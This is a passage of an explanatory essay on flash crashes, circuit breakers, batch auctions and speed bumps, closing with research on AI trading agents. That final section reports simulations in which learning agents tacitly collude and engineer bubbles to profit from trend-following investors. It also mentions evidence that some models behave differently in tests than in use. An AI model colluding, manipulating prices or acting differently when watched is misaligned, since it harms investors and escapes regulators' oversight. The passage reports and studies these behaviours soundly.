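Duffy argued that the New York Stock Exchange's limits on fast-moving shares made the 2010 crash worse, because orders went around the slowed exchange to places with fewer buyers. He gave three examples:

| Share | NYSE slowed trading at | Lowest price at |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | 2:46:10 | 2:47:54 (one cent) |
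| 3M | 2:50:36 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture fit Duffy's argument, but 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the slowdown. CFTC and SEC staff also recorded the opposite view, that the slowdowns brought in extra buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Duffy had an interest in the question, since the comparison made his exchange's pause look better. The trading firms did not blame the slowdowns, so the mismatch was probably a smaller cause than he believed.

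Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?*, simulated a market of three stocks and an index, with two exchanges for each stock. Most of the traders were programs that followed trends, traded at random or looked for arbitrage. When the larger exchange slowed down and the smaller one followed two minutes later, prices collapsed, then fell again as normal trading resumed. When the slowdowns were only a minute apart, there was a single, longer disturbance, during which the arbitrage programs often failed to bring the index back into line.

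Some of this harm was built in, because the researchers assumed that some sellers would start selling heavily as soon as the main exchange slowed. That is a reasonable guess about how people react to a slowdown.

They also tested limits that stopped prices from falling more than a set percentage below a recent price. The table gives the lowest and highest prices for two of the three stocks.

| Price limit | Stock A | Stock B |
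|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 to $47.00 | $52.70 to $56.10 |
| 40% | $4.90 to $58.90 | $1.00 to $42.00 |
| 30% | $7.40 to $44.00 | $11.20 to $41.00 |
| 20% | $9.10 to $45.10 | $17.30 to $48.40 |
| 10% | $40.30 to $52.10 | $30.70 to $49.20 |

Lee and colleagues preferred a limit between 20 and 30 percent because they saw more violent jumps at 10 and 40 percent. But the tightest limit looks best from their price ranges, because both stocks' lows rose as the limit narrowed. Stock B did best with no limit, which suggests that chance differences between the simulated sessions mattered as much as the limits. The simulations are better evidence that staggered slowdowns can do damage than they are for any particular limit.

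A halt can also take away a price that other markets rely on. When sterling crashed in October 2016, CME paused trading in its sterling futures while banks and funds went on trading the currency directly. The Bank for International Settlements thought this may have deepened the fall, because some dealers used the futures price to set their own and pulled back without it.

The index fund SPY kept trading during the E-mini's five-second pause in 2010, yet by Duffy's account its price turned at about the same moment as the E-mini's. The selling had started in the E-mini, and the selling fund's program could not switch to another market. Halting the market where the pressure begins may therefore calm the others, whereas halting one of several places to sell the same share sends sellers elsewhere. CME Group wanted one policy on price limits for shares and derivatives, in a statement reprinted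 by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). US markets have since moved that way in daytime trading. Price bands cover every exchange, and CME stops its share-index futures when the share market halts.

### The magnet effect

Some economists argue that circuit breakers cause the falls they are supposed to stop. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, people sell early for fear of being locked in, and their selling pushes prices closer to the threshold.

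In January 2016, China's regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent and ended the day's trading when it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7 percent within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulators suspended the rule that day.

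After each halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next morning, which gave them a strong reason to sell at once. But they also had bad news about the economy and the currency. The same index fell about 6 percent on 26 January, with no circuit breaker in force, so the rule was not the only reason for such large falls. The speed of the second drop on 7 January is the best evidence that the rule made the falls worse.

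According to MIT Sloan, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing compared the same model market with and without a circuit breaker in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, and share prices were generally lower with one.

In one model of trading halts, optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can sell a little after each drop, so she can survive even a 50 percent fall. If the market closes and reopens 50 percent lower, her shares are worth $100, she owes $100, and she has nothing left. She can't accept that risk, so she has to sell shares to pay off her loan before the market closes. The pessimists must then buy them, and they will do so only at a price that matches their lower valuation. Traders expect this, so the price falls earlier and moves more sharply, which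 makes it more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt.

The model shows that rational people can produce a magnet effect, but the size of the effect in practice depends on features the model leaves out. In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, as China's did at 7 percent. In the US, the first halt lasts 15 minutes and the next threshold is six percentage points away. The model also compares halts with a market in which everyone can always trade smoothly, which a halt can hardly improve on. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that circuit breakers do better in models where people have different information, such as Greenwald and Stein's from 1991. In May 2010, market makers lacked the information they needed to trade.

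### March 2020

The US market-wide rule got its first real use during the pandemic, when it stopped trading on four days in March 2020. The Golub Center suggests checking for the magnet effect by looking at how prices behave just before a halt and after trading resumes. It found large price falls that sped up as they neared the threshold.

But a price that has dropped 7 percent has usually been falling fast, whether or not that drop triggers a halt. A better comparison would be with equally bad falls in a market without a circuit breaker. On three of the four days, the halt also came within minutes of the opening, so a rush had little time to build up.

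Researchers at WFE, the trade body for the world's stock exchanges, studied trades and quotes around the halts and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt. Afterwards, on average, returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. These results count against the strongest version of the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. A weaker version is still possible, in which buyers withdraw their bids as the threshold gets closer and ordinary selling then moves the price further. The halts may also not have caused the calm that followed, because they came at extreme moments and markets tend to become calmer after those anyway.

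The New York Stock Exchange pointed out that on three of the days the market spent most of the remaining hours near the 7 percent level. But the S&P 500 closed down 9.5 percent on 12 March and 12 percent on 16 March, the latter only a point short of the second threshold. The economy really was shutting down, and when a fall reflects real news, a halt is supposed to keep it orderly rather than prevent it. By that standard the halts did reasonably well, since trading resumed each time and none of the days reached a second halt.

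### How long is long enough?

| Halt | Length | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Logic | 5 seconds in the E-mini | One futures contract |
| CME's dynamic circuit breakers | 2 minutes | A future and the contracts linked to it |
| Price bands | 5 minutes, or 10 if extended | One share, on every exchange |
| Market-wide, 7 and 13 percent | 15 minutes | All US shares and share-index futures |
| Market-wide, 20 percent | Rest of the day | The same |

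On 6 May 2010, firms seem to have needed between two and 15 minutes to check their prices, so a five-minute pause would have been long enough for some of them and a 15-minute halt for nearly all. A five-second pause can still break a chain of automatic orders, because nobody has to understand the chain for the pause to work.

The five-second pause only partly restored liquidity. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee* reports that CFTC staff found the gap between bids and offers quickly returned to normal after the pause, but the quantity waiting at the five best prices stayed much lower than before. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee advising the CFTC and SEC thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

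Setting a fixed length for a halt means guessing how long traders' checks will take. CME avoids some of this guesswork. While trading is paused, it publishes an indicative opening price based on the orders it has received. If that price is still outside an allowed range, the exchange extends the pause and checks again, up to a set number of times. The length therefore depends partly on whether buyers have placed orders. This is better than relying on a fixed time, though the orders may come from programs that have no more information than they had before the pause.

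How trading reopens after a halt deserves at least as much attention as how long the halt lasts. In August 2015, many exchange-traded funds were halted for five minutes, reopened, and were then halted again, which suggests that waiting wasn't enough when arbitrageurs still had no prices for the underlying shares. Funds need to reopen after most of their holdings have, and the auction price has to be able to move far enough to reach a sensible level.

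### Markets that never close

US exchanges have spent 2025 and 2026 preparing to trade shares nearly around the clock on weekdays. The price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and the 7 and 13 percent halts cannot be triggered before 9:30. The trading firm Optiver thinks the March 2020 halts worked well, but objects in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that no coordinated rules cover US markets outside regular hours.

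In March 2020, CME did not let share-index futures fall more than 5 percent overnight. They hit that limit on several nights, and anyone willing to sell for less had to wait for the share market to open. This may be one reason most of that month's halts came minutes after the opening. Optiver wants the overnight rule to work like the daytime one, with a halt and then a reopening, so that the price can keep adjusting.

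Halts will probably also have to last longer at night. At 3 a.m. few fund managers are at their desks, and a company may take hours to deny a false report. But a longer halt gives people more reason to sell before it begins. If the market has no daily close, the 7 percent drop that triggers a halt will also need a starting point other than the previous day's closing price.

Cryptocurrency exchanges trade continuously with no common halt, and nobody had the authority to stop them all during the forced sales of October 2025. If one exchange had paused alone, its customers could not have sold or reduced their loans there while the price kept dropping elsewhere, so each exchange had good reason to stay open. A common halt would not have reversed the part of the fall that came from the tariff news. It could have given borrowers time to add money before the forced sales, but only if the exchanges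 had also agreed not to close out positions during the halt.

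## Would trading in batches end the race?

When a halted market reopens, the exchange collects orders for a while and then executes them together at one price. Budish and colleagues want exchanges to trade this way all day, through what they call frequent batch auctions. Their 2013 draft suggested an auction every second, and the published version suggested one every tenth of a second. The aim is to end the race to snipe stale quotes. The theory behind batching doesn't address the separate problem of stopping crashes.

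### One auction, step by step

1. For a tenth of a second, traders send in sealed orders, each with a limit price. They can change or cancel them until the interval ends.
2. The exchange adds any orders left over from earlier auctions. For each possible price, it counts how many shares buyers would take and how many sellers would supply.
3. If the two sides overlap, the exchange picks the price at which supply meets demand, and every trade takes place at that price. If they don't overlap, nobody trades.
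4. If traders offer more shares at that price than others want, or the reverse, the exchange rations them. Orders left over from earlier auctions go first, and orders that arrived during the same interval get equal proportions.
5. The exchange publishes the price, the number of shares traded and the orders still waiting, and the next interval begins.

Here is an invented auction with six new orders.

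| Order | Limit price | Shares wanted or offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, buy | $50.03 | 300 | 300 |
| B, buy | $50.01 | 200 | 200 |
| C, buy | $49.99 | 200 | 0 |
| D, sell | $49.98 | 200 | 200 |
| E, sell | $50.01 | 300 | 225 |
| F, sell | $50.01 | 100 | 75 |

At $50.00, buyers want 500 shares but only D will sell, so 200 could trade. At $50.02, sellers offer 600 shares but only A will buy, so 300 could trade. At $50.01, buyers want 500 and sellers offer 600, so 500 trade, the most at any price. D asked for the lowest price, so it sells all 200 of its shares. E and F offered 400 between them and share the remaining 300, so each sells three-quarters of its offer.

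All 500 shares trade at $50.01, although A would have paid $50.03 and D would have accepted $49.98. In a continuous market, A and D would have traded at the price of whichever order was already waiting, so arriving a microsecond earlier or later could have changed the price by 5 cents a share. In the auction, it doesn't matter which of them arrived first.

### What a sniper gains

Suppose a sniper's order can reach the exchange 100 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation. In a continuous market, the sniper wins every race. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker normally has time to cancel before the auction. The sniper's lead matters only if the news arrives so late that the sniper's order can reach the exchange before the auction but the cancellation cannot. That window lasts 100 microseconds, or 0.1 percent of the interval.

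In the earlier example, the share's value jumped by 10 cents about once every ten seconds. A sniper with this lead would now get a chance to profit about once every three hours, worth 0.001 cents a second on average. The speed needed to compete cost 0.05 cents a second, so nobody would pay for it.

Batching removes most of a faster firm's advantage only if the batch interval is much longer than the firm's lead. In *Libra* (2019), a proposal for fairer order matching, a firm that is one millisecond slower than its rival gets the trade 25 percent of the time if the interval is two milliseconds, and 33 percent if it is three. By the same formula, its chance at 100 milliseconds is 49.5 percent.

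If the market maker fails to cancel in time, the snipers have to compete on price. With continuous trading in the same example, the first sniper to arrive paid $50.01 for a share worth $50.10. In an auction, a sniper who bids $50.05 beats one who bids $50.01, and both would rather bid higher than lose the share. If the two best bids are $50.09 and $50.10, the price is at least $50.09, so the market maker loses at most a cent instead of 9 cents. This works only if at least two snipers get their orders into the same auction.

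### Why batching is not a cure for crashes

In the theory, everybody knows what the share is worth, so its price can't crash for lack of buyers. On 6 May 2010, buyers held back because they didn't know what shares were worth. Auctions every tenth of a second would have run 150 times during the E-mini's last 15-second plunge without giving anybody time to look for news. If most buyers had withdrawn, each auction would have cleared against the remaining bids.

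In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim said they expected batching to put more orders in the book, making mini flash crashes less likely. This is reasonable, since many of those crashes happened when one order ran through a thin book, but it is a prediction from the theory, not a result.

According to *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), a theory of how supply and demand form in order books, batching makes prices less sensitive only to orders smaller than the volume that normally trades in one interval. On 6 May, about 40,000 E-mini contracts traded each minute, or roughly 67 in a tenth of a second, and the fund was selling 75,000. By this theory, batching would make the market much more stable only if it cleared about once an hour, and people would then probably set up other markets to trade in between.

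Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, found that auctions one minute apart significantly reduced the severity of crashes. Auctions a tenth of a second apart are enough to end the race, but both results suggest that reducing the severity of crashes requires much longer intervals. With intervals of a minute or an hour, every trade would face the kind of delay that circuit breakers impose only in emergencies.

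### A test in the laboratory

In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) tested the theory with people recruited at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They ran 24 markets of six people each, half with continuous trading and half with an auction every three seconds. Each market ran for up to eight four-minute periods.

Each participant chose to act as a market maker, act as a sniper or stay out, and a program then traded for them. Market makers also chose their spread. Anyone could pay to cut the delay in their messages from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. The share's value moved at random, and everyone could see it. Simulated investors arrived at random to buy or sell one share.

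The experimenters used three settings. In the calm one, the value jumped every four seconds on average, and in the other two it jumped every second. One of those two had few investors, and the other had more investors and a higher price for speed. Each cell gives the result for continuous trading first, then for batches.

| Measure | Calm | Volatile, few investors | Volatile, more investors | Theory's prediction |
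|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as market makers | 54%, 78% | 30%, 79% | 40%, 73% | 17%, 100% |
| Acting as snipers | 31%, 21% | 58%, 15% | 50%, 14% | 83%, 0% |
| Paying for speed | 56%, 20% | 69%, 32% | 69%, 21% | 100%, 0% |
| Narrowest spread on offer | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.68, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.15 | 0.32 to 0.57, 0 |

The share's value started at 100, and the trading screen didn't allow a spread below 0.1, so the spread in calm batch markets was about as narrow as possible. Trades in the batch markets were also closer to the true value. In the continuous markets, a burst of value changes led to more sniping and wider spreads in the seconds that followed, but it had no detectable effect in the batch markets.

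Every result moved in the direction the theory predicts, but few moved as far as predicted. The experiment's settings may explain some of the shortfall, because a speed advantage of 0.4 seconds matters for 13 percent of a three-second interval, compared with 0.1 percent in the proposal. By the theory's formula, a lone fast sniper facing slow market makers in the calm batch market could expect to earn about 0.013 a second, more than the 0.010 that speed cost, so people who bought speed in batch markets were not necessarily making a mistake. A smaller speed advantage might have favored batching more.

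The experiment had two flaws. Within a batch, the software wrongly gave priority to earlier orders at the same price, and only the batch screen showed how many others were sniping or buying speed. The experimenters thought neither made much difference. The software error, at least, would have encouraged people to buy speed in the batch markets, biasing the experiment against its result.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment copied the theory's assumptions. When a participant bought shares, the experiment immediately resold them at their true value. Nobody had to hold shares, hedge on another exchange or worry that a seller knew something they didn't. Aldrich and López Vargas describe their results as a test of the model as much as a comparison of two kinds of market. Earlier experiments without high-speed trading had more evenly balanced results. In one from 1993, bubbles and crashes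 appeared in both continuous and periodic auctions, and in another from 2000, prices in periodic auctions responded too weakly to new information.

### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. It had been the only major exchange to run auctions throughout the day, holding them every five seconds since 2014. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the new system to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded. The timing was bad for traders and researchers because the pandemic had just wiped $340 billion off the value of Taiwanese shares in two weeks.

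Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the 100 largest Taiwanese companies from November 2019 to July 2020. They compared their shares with shares in South Korea, which had responded similarly to the pandemic, and repeated the tests on months further from the switch to continuous trading. They split trading costs into what market makers lose when the price moves against them in the 15 seconds after a trade, and what covers their remaining costs and profit.

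Market makers' losses rose substantially after the switch, as the sniping theory predicts. The other part of investors' trading costs fell, but by less, so investors paid more overall. Trading volume rose, probably because snipers traded more. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others. In the least traded third of the 100 companies, the two changes canceled out and costs stayed the same.

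Other researchers judged continuous trading more favorably. Aldridge reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found that small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade after the switch, and their prices rose and became more accurate. Large companies' share prices became only marginally more accurate. Faster traders captured more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more.

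Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong shares for comparison and found lower spreads, higher volume and more stable prices under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a large market maker that profits from fast continuous markets, so its findings carry less weight than those of the academic studies, which disagree with one another.

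The academic studies conflict less than they seem to. The study unfavorable to continuous trading covers only the largest companies, and even there it found no extra cost in the least traded shares. The favorable study found most of the improvement in smaller companies. Together they suggest continuous trading hurts investors most in busy shares and may help in quiet ones. This doesn't fit the simple model of sniping, in which the cost per investor is highest where few people trade. Indriawan and colleagues attribute the pattern to heavily traded shares producing more public signals for fast firms to race on.

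The spread is also hard to measure, because an auction doesn't have one in the usual sense. Indriawan and colleagues had to use the prices of the orders left over after each auction in place of the best bid and ask.

Taiwan's five-second interval was also fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues propose, so the switch is better evidence about five-second auctions than about theirs. A 2018 study that Aldridge cites found that market quality improved overall when Taiwan shortened its interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, although the effect on the accuracy of prices was mixed. Part of the gain from continuous trading may therefore have come from ending a long wait between auctions.

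### Europe's periodic auctions

Investors in Europe can choose between batches and continuous trading because exchanges such as Cboe's run periodic auctions alongside the continuous order book. In 2018, EU rules limited trading in dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, and periodic auctions then grew. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, examined these auctions.

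ESMA's 2019 report found that traders had pegged 99.9 percent of their orders in these auctions to prices on other venues. About 80 percent of the orders crossed at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Such auctions can save investors the spread, but they depend on a continuous market for their prices, so they aren't evidence of how a market would work if everybody traded in batches. They also don't end the race, which goes on in the continuous market's order book.

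Investors seem to like batch auctions. According to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), also by Aldridge, ESMA reported in April 2026 that continuous trading on public order books lost market share between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions, batch auctions and direct trading with dealers gained it. The batch auctions were concentrated on a few venues, notably Cboe's.

Aldridge suggests that batch auctions haven't spread further because every trader has to wait for the batch to clear, however urgent the trade. In her simulation, traders as a group did 52 percent better on a continuous exchange with a visible order book than in batches. But the simulation varies only what traders can see and the order in which the market serves them, so it leaves out the benefit of ending the race. The result also depends on how much traders lose by waiting, and most investors would lose very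 little from an average wait of 50 milliseconds.

### Objections to a faster clock

Choosing the interval is harder than a calculation based on a 100-microsecond lead suggests. Sniping returns if the interval is too short, while too long an interval leaves prices out of date. Aldridge cites theoretical work by Du and Zhu, who found that when news arrives at random, a market should clear much more often than the news does so that traders can respond quickly. Frequent batches fit this advice better than Taiwan's five-second batches did.

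Traders also have a reason to wait until the last moment to send an order, when they know more. In online auctions with a fixed end, people bid late partly to keep rivals from seeing and answering their bids. Sealed orders remove that reason, but a firm that can send its order 100 microseconds later than others can still use slightly newer information. Rationing also gives traders a reason to inflate their orders. A trader who wants to sell 300 shares and expects to sell three-quarters of the order can offer 400. If everyone does this, the published number of unsold shares will exaggerate how many shares people want to sell.

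Linking exchanges may be the hardest practical problem, especially in the US, where shares trade on more than a dozen of them. If one exchange runs auctions and the others trade continuously, an order sent to the auction may wait up to a tenth of a second while prices elsewhere move. If they all run auctions at slightly different moments, fast firms can use information from one auction to trade in the next. If all the auctions happen at the same time, they can still produce different prices for the same share, and arbitrageurs can't trade on the difference until the next round.

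Hedging would also be slower. An arbitrageur who buys the E-mini and sells SPY wants both trades to happen at once, but in sealed auctions one might go through without the other, leaving the firm exposed for at least another interval. That exposure would usually cost little. Even in the E-mini's 15-second plunge, the price fell by an average of about 0.12 points, or $6 a contract, every tenth of a second, which is less than one price step. But in the half second before the pause it fell 12.75 points, or nearly $130 a contract every tenth of a second. Arbitrageurs might respond to that risk by trading less just when the link between markets matters most.

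### Speed bumps

Some exchanges slow orders down without batching them. IEX, the best-known case, began as a private trading venue, and the SEC approved it as a public exchange in 2016. It delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds.

A delay that applies equally to everyone doesn't change which message arrives first. If a sniper's order reaches the exchange 10 microseconds before the market maker's cancellation, it is still 10 microseconds ahead after the delay. The delay protects only orders that the exchange reprices itself, such as those pegged to the midpoint of the best quotes elsewhere. The exchange can reprice them while the sniper's order waits out the 350-microsecond delay.

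An exchange could protect ordinary quotes by delaying only the orders that trade against them and letting cancellations through at once. In London the median race was won by 46 microseconds, so a delay of 350 microseconds would save most stale quotes. But market makers could then also cancel before slow investors' orders went through. If a fund bought on five exchanges at the same moment, its purchases on four of them might prompt the market maker on the fifth to cancel. Batching gives nobody this advantage, because it treats all orders that arrive within an interval the same.

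Speed bumps are much easier to introduce than batch trading because they keep the continuous order book, but they also keep the rule that the first message wins.

### Why competition hasn't produced the remedy

If batching would cut investors' trading costs by anything like the 17 percent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated, an exchange that offered it should attract customers. Yet *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), which describes batching as a small reform aimed at one flaw, reports that the major exchanges had not adopted it.

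Budish, Lee and Shim's explanation is that batching would reduce what exchanges earn from selling speed. They describe the decision to switch as a prisoner's dilemma that the exchanges face repeatedly. The table gives an invented example with two exchanges. Each cell shows your exchange's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival stays continuous | Rival switches to batches |
|---|---|---|
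| You stay continuous | 10 | 2 |
| You switch to batches | 15 | 3 |

If only one of two competing exchanges switches to batch trading, it wins most of the trading and can charge for it. If both switch, trading fees fall back toward zero and neither has much speed left to sell. In any single year, an exchange earns more by switching, whatever its rival does. But it needs the SEC's approval, so it can't switch in secret, and the rival can copy it. If copying takes a year, the first exchange to switch earns 15 and then 3, a total of 18 over two years, compared with 20 for staying put. After that it falls further behind every year.

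Trading firms face a similar dilemma over speed, but they can't keep a truce because any firm can quietly buy faster equipment. Exchanges can keep a truce without discussing it, at investors' expense. A newcomer with no speed business to protect has the most reason to try something different, which fits the history of IEX. When Cboe wanted to run periodic auctions in the US, it chose one of its smaller exchanges, BYX, and planned to keep the continuous order book there too.

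Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation well, because its exchange faced little competition from other venues and still gave up batches after nearly a decade of preparation. Indriawan and colleagues suggest a simpler motive, since exchanges earn more when people trade more, and volume rose after the switch. But the exchange may also have been right that its customers were better off without batches, at least in smaller companies' shares. Jagannathan, who favors batching, says that its failure to catch on calls for careful experiments to find out what academic research may be missing.

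This matters for Hayek's argument because traders profit from correcting wrong prices, while an exchange that replaces a costly trading rule loses income. Most of the benefit goes to investors and, before long, to rival exchanges. If Budish, Lee and Shim are right, competition among exchanges can leave a bad rule in place for decades, even while competition among traders corrects prices within milliseconds. But if batching costs more than it saves, the existing rule isn't bad, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it does.

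### What regulators had done by 2026

Regulators have mostly allowed new designs without requiring them. After approving IEX, the SEC approved Cboe's periodic auctions on BYX in March 2021. In December 2022 it proposed an Order Competition Rule, which would have required a brief auction for many orders from small investors before a dealer could fill them. Each auction would have handled one order, so even this rule would not have ended continuous trading. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals.

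In Europe, ESMA proposed in 2019 to stop treating auctions that trade only at the midpoint as a source of prices. In April 2026, it called for evidence on the structure of European share markets as a whole.

None of these steps tests the original proposal. A regulator could put a sample of shares into tenth-of-a-second auctions on every exchange at once and leave similar shares in continuous trading. That would avoid most of the problems with the evidence from Taiwan and Europe, and no exchange would have to worry about moving first.

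## Do the lessons carry over to markets of AI agents?

Trading halts and batch auctions deal with programs that follow rules people wrote in advance. Firms are now trying out AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it. Some learn a trading strategy by trial and error. Others use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to interpret a situation and decide what to do. The lessons of 2010 apply to these agents if they react to one another as the older programs did, and if people can't check them any faster than they could check those programs.

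### What officials expect

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the whole financial system, told MPs that the Bank currently saw no such threat from AI in trading. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall said the risks to watch included herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, and closer links between markets such as that for UK government bonds. If the Bank had concerns, it would tend to speak to the firms before regulators. That approach suits a risk that builds over months, but it would be far too slow for a fall like the E-mini's.

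In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it still saw no sign of firms using advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The committee had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach, but the Bank disagreed and said it was testing the risks with scenarios and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

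Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the likely reason for the calm in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal. Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same triggers could then amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones.

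Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's monitoring of the financial sector, thinks future flash crashes may have less to do with faulty code than with many AI systems responding at once to the same information (*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, July 2026). Knight Capital's losses came from a coding error, but the 2010 crash already looked more like Adrian's forecast, with many programs reacting to the same falling price. He also cites IMF analysis that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones.

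None of these officials claimed that AI agents had caused a crash. Their warnings rest on reasoning from earlier episodes and on simulations.

### Speculators that learn to build bubbles

At the Sintra conference, the Wharton economist Itay Goldstein described experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that pay. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, used a version called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation it can recognize. In the simplest form, it updates the score after each try like this:

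new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest payoff

The number α sets how much the latest result counts. The agent usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another, and it does this less often as training goes on.

Goldstein and his colleagues Winston Dou and Yan Ji put several such agents into a simulated market as speculators with private information about an asset's value. Speculators who all trade hard on the same information move the price against one another, so a cartel would trade less and earn more. The agents earned cartel-like profits when there was little or a lot of random trading, but not when there was a moderate amount. When there was little, they learned that aggressive trades set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot, they dropped aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".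 In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices less informative.

In a second set of experiments, the agents could also plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price is rising and sell because it is falling. Suppose good news lifts a share's value from $100 to $104. The speculators buy together and push the price past $104, which leads the feedback investors to buy. The speculators then sell to them at, say, $110, and the price drops back to $104.

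Human speculators would find this hard to arrange without talking. Once the price is well above the value, each of them gains by selling before the others, and if no bubble forms, the group can't easily punish whoever held back. The agents solved both problems without communicating, by finding rules triggered by the price. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created and then burst bubbles.

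This danger differs from the one in 2010, when HFTs sold as the E-mini fell but nobody needed to plan the fall. It is also a legal difficulty, because existing enforcement often relies on intent. Navinder Sarao was convicted of spoofing, an offense that requires intending to cancel an order. Goldstein points out that regulators look for communication or intent when they police collusion, and learning agents may manipulate prices with neither.

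Goldstein thinks such results carry over to real markets because the agents can't tell a simulation from the real thing. That is true of simple agents that choose actions from a table of scores. But a simulated market stays the same while the agents train, whereas in a real one the other traders change their behavior and a firm loses money on every bad experiment. His argument is weaker for more advanced AI, since Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use.

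*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) also shows that feedback traders have an amplifying effect, but it derives this mathematically rather than from a simulation. It also finds a threshold beyond which market makers collapse. In a range of conditions around that threshold, the outcome depends on history, so market makers who are already present stay, but those who have left don't come back. In 2010, firms also left faster than they returned, although they were waiting for people to finish their checks.

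The same theory suggests that regulators need statistics that track prices over time. If price changes are independent, the variance of ten-minute changes is ten times that of one-minute changes, and a higher ratio is a sign of trend-chasing. Such a test could warn that a market has become fragile over weeks. But it needs many observations, so it would be of little use during a 15-second plunge.

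### Agents that leave too early

An experiment published by the European Central Bank in May 2026 comes closer to the problem in 2010, when buyers withdrew. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave AI agents shares in a simulated investment fund and let each one decide whether to redeem them early or stay until the fund's investment paid off. Staying pays less if many others redeem, so an agent has to judge both the fund and the other agents. The researchers compared Q-learning agents with agents run by large language models.

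| Setting | Theory | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see the fund's condition | All stay if it is strong, all redeem if it is weak, and either can happen in between | Match the theory at the extremes and switch together at a sharp cutoff | Match the theory at the extremes but split in between |
| The investment may also default, with the same average return | No change | Redeem far too often, even when the fund is strong | No change |
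| Each agent gets its own imprecise signal about the fund | Each redeems if its signal is below a cutoff | Some keep redeeming, more than is efficient | Redeem close to the predicted cutoff |

Anand and colleagues explain the excessive redemptions by the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1.00, while staying pays 1.30 with 90% probability and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.17. An agent with α at 0.3 has correctly scored staying at 1.17 when a default happens. The score falls to 0.7 × 1.17, or 0.82, which is below 1.00, so the agent starts redeeming. Two good results in a row would lift the score back above 1.00, but the agent has to try staying again to get them, and by then it seldom experiments.

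The language-model agents reasoned about average payoffs, so a rare default didn't disrupt them, but they had trouble predicting one another. Agents with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the rest would do, and each acted sensibly on its own belief. The researchers saw this in the reasoning the models wrote out before deciding.

The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that two kinds of AI can behave very differently in the same market. It can't show what faster agents would do, because the agents decide in rounds and none gains by moving sooner. A redemption game also has no falling market price, which was the main signal in 2010.

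### Language models as traders

Researchers have also run language models through a herding experiment that economists first ran with people. Lee (2026) describes a version with four sessions of eight traders per treatment, in which each trader's decision was the average response of four language models. In one treatment, informed traders knew there was a 95 percent chance that the previous trades came from someone informed, while the market maker put the chance at about 14 percent. The price therefore moved too little after each trade, and copying earlier traders could be the profitable choice.

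The AI traders relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But with explicit guidance to maximize profit, which a trading firm will give its agents, they followed the crowd when that was profitable. Averaging four models also removes the disagreement between them, so the experiment can't show how a market of differing agents would behave.

Instructions had a strong effect in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) too. When researchers gave every agent in a simulated market the same nudge towards habits that had been common in earlier bubbles, the agents abandoned their estimates of value, followed the trend and made the bubbles bigger. Instructions to stick to fundamental value reduced mispricing, and the paper recommends that regulators use such instructions to prevent crashes. But firms write the instructions. An agent told to buy whatever is cheap would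 have lost money as prices fell on 6 May, and its owner might well have told it to stop.

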